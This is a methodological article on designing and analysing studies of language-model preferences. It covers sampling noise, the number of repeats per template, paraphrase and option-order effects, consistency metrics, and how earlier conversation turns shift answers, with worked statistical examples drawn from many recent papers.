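Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model picks x over y, averaged over all the templates that would be acceptable. The researcher draws n templates, asks each one k times and averages the answers. Template i has its own choice rate p(i), and one answer to it is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance p(i) × (1 − p(i)). The variance of the average is

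Var = σ²(between) / n + σ²(within) / (n × k)

where σ²(between) is the variance of the choice rates across templates and σ²(within) is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed template. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, prove this for benchmark scores, with test questions in the place of templates. More templates shrink both terms, but more repeats shrink only the second.

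The first term assumes that the templates are a sample from a much larger population. If that population is small, the term is too large, and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) corrects it by multiplying it by (1 − M/N), where M is the number of items drawn from a finite list of N. When the study covers the whole list, the first term is zero and more repeats can reduce the remaining error toward zero.

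### Four templates, ten answers each

A team puts the same choice to a model in four templates, ten times each. The model picks x at rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The naive standard error treats the forty answers as independent tosses of one coin:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.077

But the ten answers to one template share that template's effect on the choice, so the correct calculation uses the four rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 0.258, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.129. The naive 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75. The correct interval runs from 0.19 to the maximum of 1, partly because four rates leave only three degrees of freedom, which requires a larger multiplier. The data are therefore compatible with a typical template that favours y.

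To predict how other designs would perform, the team has to separate the two variances. The four rates have a variance of 0.0667, part of which is noise. The average of p × (1 − p) is 0.19, and multiplying by 10/9 to correct for the small number of answers per template gives σ²(within) = 0.211. A tenth of that, 0.021, is the noise in each rate, which leaves σ²(between) = 0.0456. Zhang and colleagues skip this subtraction when they estimate their formula from data, so they count the noise twice. Their method would give 0.145 here instead of 0.129, though the excess is small with the 50 answers per prompt they collected.

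| Templates | Repeats of each | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.129 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.087 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.109 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 0.065 |

Making ten times as many calls with the same four templates reduces the error only from 0.129 to 0.109, and no number of repeats can bring it below 0.107. The naive standard error, however, would fall to 0.024. Using sixteen templates reduces the error much more, with fewer than half as many calls. The naive formula is correct only when every call uses a new template. The difference between 0.077 and 0.080 comes from the small-sample correction.

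These projections all assume that new templates would vary as much as the first four. With so few templates, the team may first want to know whether they differ at all. If the templates did not differ, the ten-answer rates would still scatter around 0.6 with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. The observed variance is 2.8 times that, and chance would produce a spread at least this wide about 4 per cent of the time. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses a related test, Levene's, on models' choices between items such as names and cities, and concludes that the prompts differ by more than sampling noise.

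Many studies do not vary the wording. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) puts each question to six models 15 times, in one standard wording. This is reasonable for checking whether answers to a fixed set of questions agree with each other, but the 15 repeats do not show how other wordings would change the answers.

### The best number of repeats per template

Adding templates takes work, because someone has to write each one and check that it asks the same question. Let a new template cost C and a call cost c. A budget B then pays for n = B / (C + c × k) templates, and the variance of the average becomes

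Var = (C + c × k) × (σ²(between) + σ²(within) / k) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One, c × k × σ²(between), grows with k, and the other, C × σ²(within) / k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √( (C / c) × (σ²(within) / σ²(between)) )

In the example, the ratio of the variances is 4.6. If adding a template uses as much of the budget as 20 calls, the best number of repeats is about ten, and if it uses as much as one call, the best number is two. If templates use none of the budget, the best number is the smallest possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this limiting case and recommends one response per prompt and as many prompts as the budget allows. Repeating at least some of the prompts is still worthwhile, because it helps tell noise apart from interactions.

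In Messing's simulation based on safety ratings, differences between the rated items made up about 80 per cent of the variance, so the best plan was to use calls on new items first and on new prompt variants once the items ran out. Asking about each item three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best plan at every call budget.

The argument for few repeats assumes the score is a plain average. A score that multiplies two noisy rates has an extra variance term that falls with the square of the number of repeats. For such scores, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* finds that the best design lies between one repeat of many items and many repeats of a few.

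Extra repeats also reduce the standard error more when the templates are a fixed facet. If a company only ever uses the four templates above, the standard error is 0.073 with ten repeats and 0.023 with a hundred. Extra repeats are similarly useful for comparing two exact prompts. If their choice rates are 0.7 and 0.5, a researcher needs about 90 answers to each prompt for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

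The number of repeats can vary across prompts. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question calls in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers. A short pilot can estimate these standard deviations. For the four templates, which would get between 7 and 12 calls each, this would lower the noise by less than 2 per cent. It helps more when a list mixes nearly unanimous choices with close ones.

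However, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make this method less efficient than equal repeats. For example, when the answers are choices, a template with a true rate of 0.9 gives five identical answers in a row 59 per cent of the time, and the method would then assign it no further calls.

### Measured noise shares

The best number of repeats depends on how large the noise is relative to the other variation, and this ratio differs greatly between kinds of answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models where a traveller would fly from a given airport. The models had to assign probabilities to the destinations on a list of 300 US airports. The study repeated prompts up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2.

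The favourites settled quickly, with both answers sharing the same top five airports in 36 of 74 pairs from Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. The less likely destinations kept changing. For flights from Indianapolis, the list grew from 19 airports in one answer to 32 over twenty answers, while Llama's smallest model named 100 over twenty. A few repeats are therefore enough to find a model's favourites, but not to estimate how often it makes its rarer choices.

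The noise also depended on the form of the question. When Huang and colleagues asked the 70-billion model to name just one destination, it chose Chicago O'Hare all 300 times. Even at a temperature of 1, it chose it 97 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects the answers more than the prompt does, but noise may account for part of their evidence. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets with nothing in common. Adding a persona to the prompt shifted the 70-billion-parameter model's answers by 0.13, but two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.17 on average. The smallest model's answers differed from those of the two larger models by 0.47 and 0.50, but its own repeated answers differed from each other by 0.48. These comparisons between models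 seem to rest on one answer per persona. When the models answered a single prompt twenty times each, the differences between them fell to between 0.17 and 0.33, as expected if noise had inflated the larger figures.

A study of creative tasks, which did not measure preferences, has the cleanest design for estimating noise. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each, 12,000 in all. They fitted a mixed-effects model to two scores from the same answers:

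| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt share for originality reflects more than wording, since five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies such as giving the model a creative persona. The noise share is low partly because each originality score averages dozens of ideas. A forced choice contains only one answer, and in the four-template example noise makes up 82 per cent of the variance of single answers.

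Studies of which brands chatbots recommend come closer to measuring preferences. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed how many brands three models named in response to 250 different questions, each asked five times of each model. Noise was 16 per cent of the variance. It was 93 per cent across five versions of a single question about gifts, answered by one model. The share was higher because the five versions hardly differed from one another, while the noise in a single answer was about the same size in both data sets. To reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.8, the number of runs per prompt has to be four times the ratio of the noise variance to the variance between prompts. This gives one run for the 250 questions and 56 for the five versions, though the uncertainty around the figure of 56 has no finite upper limit.

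The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the data behind them turned out to be synthetic. Żatuchin has withdrawn those numbers and now recommends a pilot for each study. A company affiliated with Żatuchin sells a product that uses the method. The 56 runs are also the number needed to tell the five wordings apart, so a researcher who wants to average over wordings does not need them.

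*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, also by Żatuchin, breaks down by source the variance in sentiment scores for 12,933 answers about brands. The residual, which includes interactions as well as noise, is 69 per cent of the variance, so noise accounts for at most that much. The shares also depend on which languages are included. Without the English answers, the language share falls from 26 to 5 per cent and the residual rises to 91 per cent.

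Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Unusual, compared noise with wording effects in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. They measured the overlap between two lists of recommended brands as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 between repeats of one prompt, but only 0.29 between rewordings, such as "top" for "best". The comparison is approximate because the repeats and the rewordings came from different sets of questions. The gap may also be smaller for questions that need no search, because the models searched the web before they answered and a new wording can bring up different pages.

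### Why temperature zero is not a shortcut

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give nearly the same answer on every repeat, but that answer shows only which option is more probable. Greedy decoding therefore rounds every choice rate to 0 or 1. In the four-template example, rates of 0.9 and 0.7 become 1, a rate of 0.3 becomes 0, and the rate of 0.5 becomes either 0 or 1 depending on a tiny difference in probability. The average changes from 0.6 to either 0.75 or 0.5, and the standard error across templates roughly doubles, to between 0.25 and 0.29.

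*Mind the Gap* uses greedy decoding and presents the stability of its rankings across identical runs as a sign that they reflect the model's real tendencies. Greedy decoding would produce that stability whether or not the model's preferences were strong. The five templates for each pair of values are better evidence, because they vary the prompt wording, which can still affect the answers under greedy decoding.

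Where a developer reveals token probabilities, calculating the choice rate from them avoids both sampling noise and rounding. Four calls would then give the standard error of 0.107, which is the lowest that repeats could achieve. This method does not work for models that reason before answering, because the final probabilities depend on the sampled reasoning.

Answers from models that run on a company's servers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Haase and colleagues attribute the variation to such rounding and to how graphics chips split up the work and group requests into batches. The resulting differences in raw scores are tiny, but when two tokens are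 almost tied they can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ. In Huang and colleagues' study, twenty answers from the 70-billion-parameter model named 27 different airports in total at temperature zero, compared with 32 at a temperature of 0.2.

The formula for the variance of an average assumes that repeats are independent, so it does not account for variation that affects many calls at once. On a benchmark of 12,187 questions, independent noise should spread the scores of fifty runs over only about one percentage point. The best and worst runs of one small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested were ten points apart, so something probably affected whole runs. Żatuchin notes that companies can change their safety filters, or how they batch and route requests, without changing a model's version number. He recommends comparing early repeats with late ones.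 Repeats made within a few minutes of each other would miss such changes.

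## How far do wording, option order and answer labels change the result?

Repeating a prompt more times reduces sampling noise, but every repeat has the same wording, option order and labels. A researcher could change any of these and still ask the same question. For example, "Which do you prefer?" could become "Which do you favour?", the kayak could come before the money, and the labels could be 1 and 2 instead of A and B. Other changes affect more than how the question is presented. Adding an answer such as "depends" changes which replies are possible, and asking other questions earlier in the same conversation changes what the model has already read.

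### Running a study under many wordings

Benchmarks have often used a single prompt per task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a thesis on training models to be less sensitive to wording, describes two 2024 papers that showed the risk of doing so. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompt could change which models performed best.

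Researchers can account for wording effects with multi-prompt evaluation, which means running the whole study under each of several paraphrases and reporting the spread of the results along with the average. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the gap between the best and worst paraphrase, because the gap grows with the number of paraphrases. If the results follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.3 standard deviations with five paraphrases and 4.5 with fifty. For preferences, it also helps to report the share of paraphrases under which x beats y, because an average win rate of 60 per cent can come from paraphrases that all give about 60 per cent or from paraphrases that favour different options.

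A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but in the worst case the answers to more than 23 per cent of questions switched between right and wrong. In Sadrieh's own tests, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability per example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so looking for one good template does not solve the problem. Two templates could both favour the safer policy in 60 per cent of pairs and still disagree about many of them.

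*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that rewording a question made responses only slightly less similar. It collected 20 responses from each of 42 models to 30 questions in five wordings. Responses to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, and responses to different wordings 0.781. This score compares the meaning of whole texts, so it could miss changes in preference. For example, a paragraph that recommends Lisbon and one that recommends Porto would probably count as similar.

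### Writing paraphrases that ask the same thing

Researchers can have a language model write the paraphrases. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* started from "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and asked a model for ten paraphrases at a time, five times, showing it the earlier ones to avoid duplicates. This produces variety quickly, but the wording drifts as the obvious phrasings run out. When asked one of the fifty paraphrases, "which one would you put first?", Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first in the alphabet, which makes sense if the question is read as being about ordering. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also gave unusual results in some comparisons, even though it seems to ask the same thing as the original.

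Only the second of these prompts is evidence that wording matters when the meaning stays the same. Both would probably pass an automatic similarity check. A better check is to show people pairs of templates, without any model's answers, and ask whether a sensible person could answer the two differently.

The study used the fifty wordings to ask models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented city names. Five models each compared 200 pairs of each kind in both orders, for a total of 20,000 choices per kind. For each wording, the study calculated how often models chose the item with a given feature, such as a name starting with a vowel. Some wordings strengthened a preference, others removed it, and for a number of features the preference reversed.

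Wording accounted for 1 to 20 per cent of the variance, and the pair of items for 3 to 43 per cent. Most of the rest is labelled noise, but the regression has no term for the interaction between wording and pair, so these percentages may understate the effect of wording. However, differences between wordings were not significant for Gemini 3 Flash on numbers or names.

Taking paraphrases from published studies avoids some of the drift in meaning. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) did this for most parts of a personality test. They counted wordings as equivalent if researchers might realistically write them, which is a looser standard than having the same meaning. One of their instructions uses liking to spend time with others as an example, which is close to a trait the test measures. Another tells the model to match its description. They wrote the persona variants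 themselves. In one persona, a woman sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, and in a supposedly equivalent version she has financial struggles and is under economic pressure.

### Counterbalancing order and labels

Asking about the money and the kayak in both orders was an example of counterbalancing, or presenting every pair equally often in each arrangement. Without it, a model that always picks option A would seem to prefer whichever outcome came first, and repeating or paraphrasing the question would not reveal the problem.

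Swapping the order of the options does not show whether the model favours the letter A or the first place on the list. To separate these, a researcher also needs lists in which the first option is labelled B and the second A, which makes four versions of each question. A model that favours the letter picks the first option only in the two versions where it is labelled A, while a model that favours the first place picks it in all four. Five options have 120 possible orders, which is too many to run, so a researcher can instead use a Latin square, a set of five orders in which each option appears once in each place. For a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the only other order that makes sense is the reverse.

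Averaging the win rates from the two orders stops the lean from favouring either option, but it also makes the preference look weaker. In the logistic formula, suppose x has an advantage of 1 over y in log-odds, which alone gives a win rate of 73 per cent, and the lean towards the first option is 3. Then x wins 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent when it comes second, an average of 55 per cent. Averaging the log-odds, 4 and −2, recovers the advantage of 1. A regression with a term for position also recovers it, and works better when one option wins every time.

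In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts stated a time horizon, from one month to fifty years, and others stated none. Combining these variations with the order of the options, two sets of labels (a/b and x/y) and eight descriptions of the scenario gave 960 prompts per model.

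With no horizon stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum 100 per cent of the time when it came second and 23 per cent when it came first. The average of 62 per cent hides this effect of order and looks like a mild preference for waiting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute that apparent preference entirely to position, which goes slightly too far, because a model that followed only position would have chosen the larger sum 100 and 0 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 96 and 92 per cent of the time, so its preference hardly depends on the order.

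The effect of order also varied within each model. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the same choice after the options swapped places:

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
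| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

At a horizon of two years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum half the time and changed its choice whenever the options swapped places. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this tendency to choose by position as a way of expressing indifference. That interpretation does not fit well here, because only the six-month payment arrives within two years, so one answer is clearly better. The model probably falls back on position when it fails to work out the answer. A researcher who saw only the 50 per cent average could not tell this from indifference.

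Changing the labels mattered less. Most models gave almost the same answers with a/b as with x/y at horizons of six months and ten years, which match one of the payment dates, but some became less stable between one and five years. Changing the scenario description moved some models by more than 20 percentage points and others hardly at all, but some descriptions emphasise long-term thinking, so they change more than the wording. Each prompt ran only once. If the answers were sampled, a model that picks the larger sum 96 per cent of the time in either order would give the same answer in both orders only 92 per cent of the time. Order may therefore have had no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with no horizon, where its answers matched 92 per cent of the time.

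### What the consistency metrics can and cannot show

Agreement under swapped order is the share of pairs in which the same outcome wins in both orders. The example below uses four invented models to show how this differs from agreement between repeats of one prompt. Outcome x comes before y in the alphabet.

| Model | Same choice on a repeat | Same choice after a swap | x wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
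| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks x 90% of the time in either order | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Always picks the first in the alphabet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model that always picks A chooses the same option on every repeat but switches options whenever the order is swapped. The third model has no order effect, yet its agreement is only 82 per cent, because two independent choices match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Agreement after a swap therefore needs to be compared with agreement between repeats.

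Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance. If P is the observed agreement between two sets of answers and E is the agreement expected from unrelated answers with the same overall frequencies,

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90 per cent of propositions under each of two templates. Unrelated answers would agree 82 per cent of the time, so an observed agreement of 85 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.17. One drawback of kappa is that it can be low for a model that gives almost the same answer to everything, because the agreement expected by chance is already high. For pairwise choices, kappa also depends on which option in each pair is coded as x. For a model that always picks A, kappa between the original and reversed orders is 0 if x came first in every pair of the first run, and −1 if x came first in half of them. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two sets of answers.

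The intraclass correlation applies to scores and is the share of their variance that comes from differences between the outcomes. When it ignores shifts that affect all outcomes equally, it equals the generalizability coefficient for one template, which is 0.65 in the worked table of three outcomes and three templates. Both rise when the list of outcomes is more varied.

Spearman's rho compares two rankings. With d as the difference between an outcome's two ranks and n outcomes,

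ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Because it gives most weight to large moves, it is not very sensitive to changes among neighbouring outcomes. If a new wording completely reverses the middle 20 outcomes in a list of 100 and leaves the rest alone, rho is still 0.98. Rho also uses only ranks, so it can't show whether the preferences became stronger or weaker.

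Kendall's W measures the agreement between m rankings at once. For each outcome, add up its ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

In the worked table, the outcomes rank A, B, C under two templates and A, C, B under the third. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, so S is 14 and W is 0.78. That is less agreement than it sounds, because three random rankings would give a W of 0.33 on average. W also does not show which template gave the different ranking or which outcomes changed places.

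None of these metrics can show that a preference means what the researcher thinks it means. A model that always picks the first name in the alphabet would score perfectly on all of them. *Bouba Beats Kiki*, for example, counted the choices that contradict the best possible single ranking of the items. When the items were numbers, a third of the choices did so for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and only 0.2 per cent for "which one would you put first?" The model treated the second question, which produced the most consistent preferences, as a request to sort.

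### Comparing wording effects with the differences of interest

Small gaps between models are as vulnerable to wording as small gaps between outcomes. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, using a map that places countries by their answers to survey questions on topics such as religion, abortion and trust. Other researchers had placed language models on the same map and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

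Nguyen and Ahmad put ten of the survey questions to 12 models. They asked each question ten times with different random sampling seeds, then once under each of 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the combined variation from seeds and prompts was larger than the typical difference between models. The highest ratio was 5.56.

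The friendly or combative tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. The exact positions were therefore not stable, but all ten models that gave enough answers to have a position were in the half of the map associated with self-expression.

The ratio is probably too strict in some respects. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. The open models answered the 30 prompts at temperature zero, where a tiny shift between two nearly tied answers changes the answer completely. One of the ten descriptions is a "world citizen", which may well change the answer to a question about national pride. Most importantly, the ratio describes the noise in a single answer. Averaging over 30 independent prompts would shrink the wording part by a factor of about 5.5, although these prompts combine three tones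 with ten descriptions, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent draws.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of a model whose answers were stable across repeats but not across wordings. Its ten repeats never differed, because Nguyen and Ahmad queried it at settings meant to remove randomness. But on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of the 29 other prompts produced a different answer from the reference prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad call these changes "sign flips", but they count any change on the ten-point scale. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.23, so many of the changes were probably a point or two, not reversals. Several models always gave the top score on this question, which made it look reliable for the group as a whole.

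Rewording questions for convenience can also add noise. In an earlier version of the study, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because an Arabic-language model, AceGPT, sometimes refused to say how important God was. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the survey's wording, its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

Schwager and colleagues varied more parts of the prompt at once. They gave 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, five personas and a personality questionnaire. For each persona and question, they built 625 prompts by crossing five wordings of the persona, five instructions, five wordings of the question and five sets of answer symbols (1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5). They read the probabilities of the five answers directly, so their results contain no sampling noise.

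The study compared two sets of probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set into the other. Moving all of it from "agree" to "strongly agree" gives a distance of 1. Between supposedly equivalent prompts, the average distance on the main questionnaire was 0.50 to 1.05, about half a step to a full step on a five-step scale. Changing the instructions or answer symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did.

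They then divided the variation among the persona and the four other parts of the prompt. Even in the models with 14 billion parameters, the four parts together explained more of the variation than the persona did for some questions. This comparison sets four sources against one, and the result depends on how different the five personas are. Many of the answers are hard to predict from knowing that someone likes yoga and street photography, so the persona effect may have been small for that reason. The instructions also had a large effect, but it is doubtful that their different versions were equivalent. The effect of the answer symbols is harder to explain away, because the symbols carry no meaning. The study did not vary the order of the options.

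### Are larger models more stable?

Some evidence supports the common reply that these effects are limited to small or old models. In Schwager and colleagues' tests, the average distance between equivalent prompts fell from 1.05 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.58 for the largest, and from 0.82 to 0.58 for Llama. Order had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.7 in the time-preference study. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models on votes in Congress, court cases and survey questions. The median Fleiss' kappa across identical repeats was above 0.95, and changing the order of the options left the answers largely the same, except for the smallest model.

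That study ran at temperature zero, so the agreement between repeats is little evidence of strong preferences. The result for option order shows only that the most probable answer was stable when the order changed. Many of the bills and cases may also have had one clearly favoured answer.

Other results go against the reply that larger models are more stable. The distance between equivalent prompts grew with model size in the Gemma models and was larger in the two bigger Ministral models than in the smallest. GPT-4o was noisier than GPT-4o-mini in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. Sadrieh cites measurements by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 0.156 in the 70-billion-parameter version, though these models date from 2023. A small model can also be stable because it does not process part of the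 prompt, as Schwager and colleagues conclude for the smallest Llama.

Another objection is that the usual measurements exaggerate the problem at any size. Schwager and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who argue that exact matching of answers and reading token probabilities both inflate measured sensitivity to prompts. This is a fair criticism of a design that counts every changed digit as a flip, but it does not explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from 100 to 23 per cent when two options swapped places.

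Training may matter as much as size. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 have the same number of parameters, but at a two-year horizon the first kept its choice after 65 per cent of swaps and the second never did.

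## Do earlier questions and conversation history change what a model prefers?

Swapping the options within a question doesn't control for the order of the questions themselves, which survey researchers have long known affects answers. Kang (2026) recounts an example in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice-President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, with half the respondents asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Among respondents asked about him first, 50 per cent said Clinton was honest and trustworthy, compared with 68 per cent for Gore. When each man came second, the figures were 57 per cent for Clinton and 60 per cent for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

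Psychologists call this assimilation, because the second answer moves towards the first. The opposite is contrast, where the first question sets a standard that pushes the second answer away, as when an ordinary meal seems poor after a question about an excellent one. People seem to carry over the thoughts that a question brings to mind more than the answer itself. If about 40 per cent of respondents simply repeated their first answer, that would explain the Gallup figures fairly well, but order effects would then grow with the gap between the two items, and Kang notes that human survey data show almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04).

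### Earlier answers as part of the input

A language model retains nothing between questions, so its earlier answers can affect the next one only if they are included in the text it receives. Models are trained to continue text, so what that text contains strongly affects their answers. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites evidence that models are at least as susceptible as people to priming by related words.

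The effect of an earlier answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to keep its first answer to a question when that answer was visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then switched answers 33.2 per cent of the time with the first answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden.

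Because the history is only text, a researcher can edit it, which nobody can do with a human respondent's memory. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used this to measure the pull of one answer on the next. The study took 120 topics, such as chess, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each ("Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?"). It asked them in pairs, 3,600 in all, and inserted the model's first answer instead of letting the model choose it. One copy of the conversation contained "Yes" and the other "No", and everything else was identical. The coupling between the two questions is

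κ = log-odds(yes to question 2, after "Yes") − log-odds(yes to question 2, after "No")

A positive coupling means that the second answer follows the first, and a negative one that it moves away.

Armstrong ran this test on 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, telling them to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average, and by 71 in the smallest Qwen3 model. A first "Yes" made a second more likely in 12 to 100 per cent of question pairs, depending on the model, but made it less likely in most pairs for 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions. Some of these negative effects are reasonable, since someone who has just called chess a sport may be less ready to call it mainly a hobby.

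The framing could reverse the direction of carry-over. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a positive coupling in 12 per cent of pairs when framed as a survey respondent and in 81 per cent when framed as a helpful assistant. When the direction reverses, a correction estimated under one framing would increase the error under the other.

Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and replacing "No" with "Yes" shifts that list in much the same direction whatever the topic. When Armstrong fixed the component along this direction at a typical value, at most 17 per cent of the coupling remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75 per cent.

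The results for attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, varied with model size. In the smallest instruction-trained models, copying the output of ten heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation reproduced the whole effect, and disabling those heads left a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter class, the ten most important heads carried only 28 to 40 per cent of the effect, so removing a few heads would not make a large model ignore its earlier answers. Removing the shared direction nearly does this, but in three models it also changed more than a tenth of the answers to questions asked alone. Deleting the earlier turns is easier for a preference study.

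Many of the inserted answers were ones that the model would almost never have given. In about two thirds of the test pairs, the model gave one answer to the second question at least 99 per cent probability when that question came alone, and every question also served as a first question. Kang's design corrects for this by reading the probabilities of the first answer, following both branches, and weighting each branch by its probability.

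Kang asked one model 18 pairs of questions, mostly from old American polls. In 12 pairs, asking a question second instead of first changed the share of one answer by more than 30 percentage points for at least one of the two questions. The shifts in the Gallup poll were 7 and 8 points. In four pairs, the answers to both questions shifted by less than 3 points. The model was almost certain of its answers in 17 of the 18 pairs, so an earlier question tended either to leave an answer unchanged or to flip it. The answer labels also mattered. In one pair, the shifts for the two questions added up to 156 points with the labels A and B assigned one way and 5 points with them swapped.

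These effects are large, but they again come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling reversed with the framing and which chose by position in the time-preference study. Other models may well be steadier.

### A history of many judgments

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested longer histories in a setting closer to commercial use, where companies save money by running many items through a single conversation. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. These were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes", or half of each. The study ran each combination ten times at a temperature of 1, making 84,088 calls in total.

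Temkit reports an overall effect of d = −0.17, where d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. The average shift was 0.054, so the standard deviation was about 0.32, and many individual items therefore moved much further than the average, in both directions. The shift differed significantly from zero in ten of the 12 models. In 15.3 per cent of the combinations, the most common answer differed from the one in a fresh conversation. Five earlier turns had about the same effect as fifty, and mostly negative histories shifted answers 1.5 times as much as mostly positive ones.

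The direction of the effect needs care. Temkit describes it as a pull towards whichever answer dominated the history, but the score is defined as the change in the chance of a particular answer, and that answer differs between conditions:

| History | Answer counted | Average score | Change in the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | up 11 points |
| Half and half | "no" | −0.101 | up 10 points |
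| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | up 5 points |

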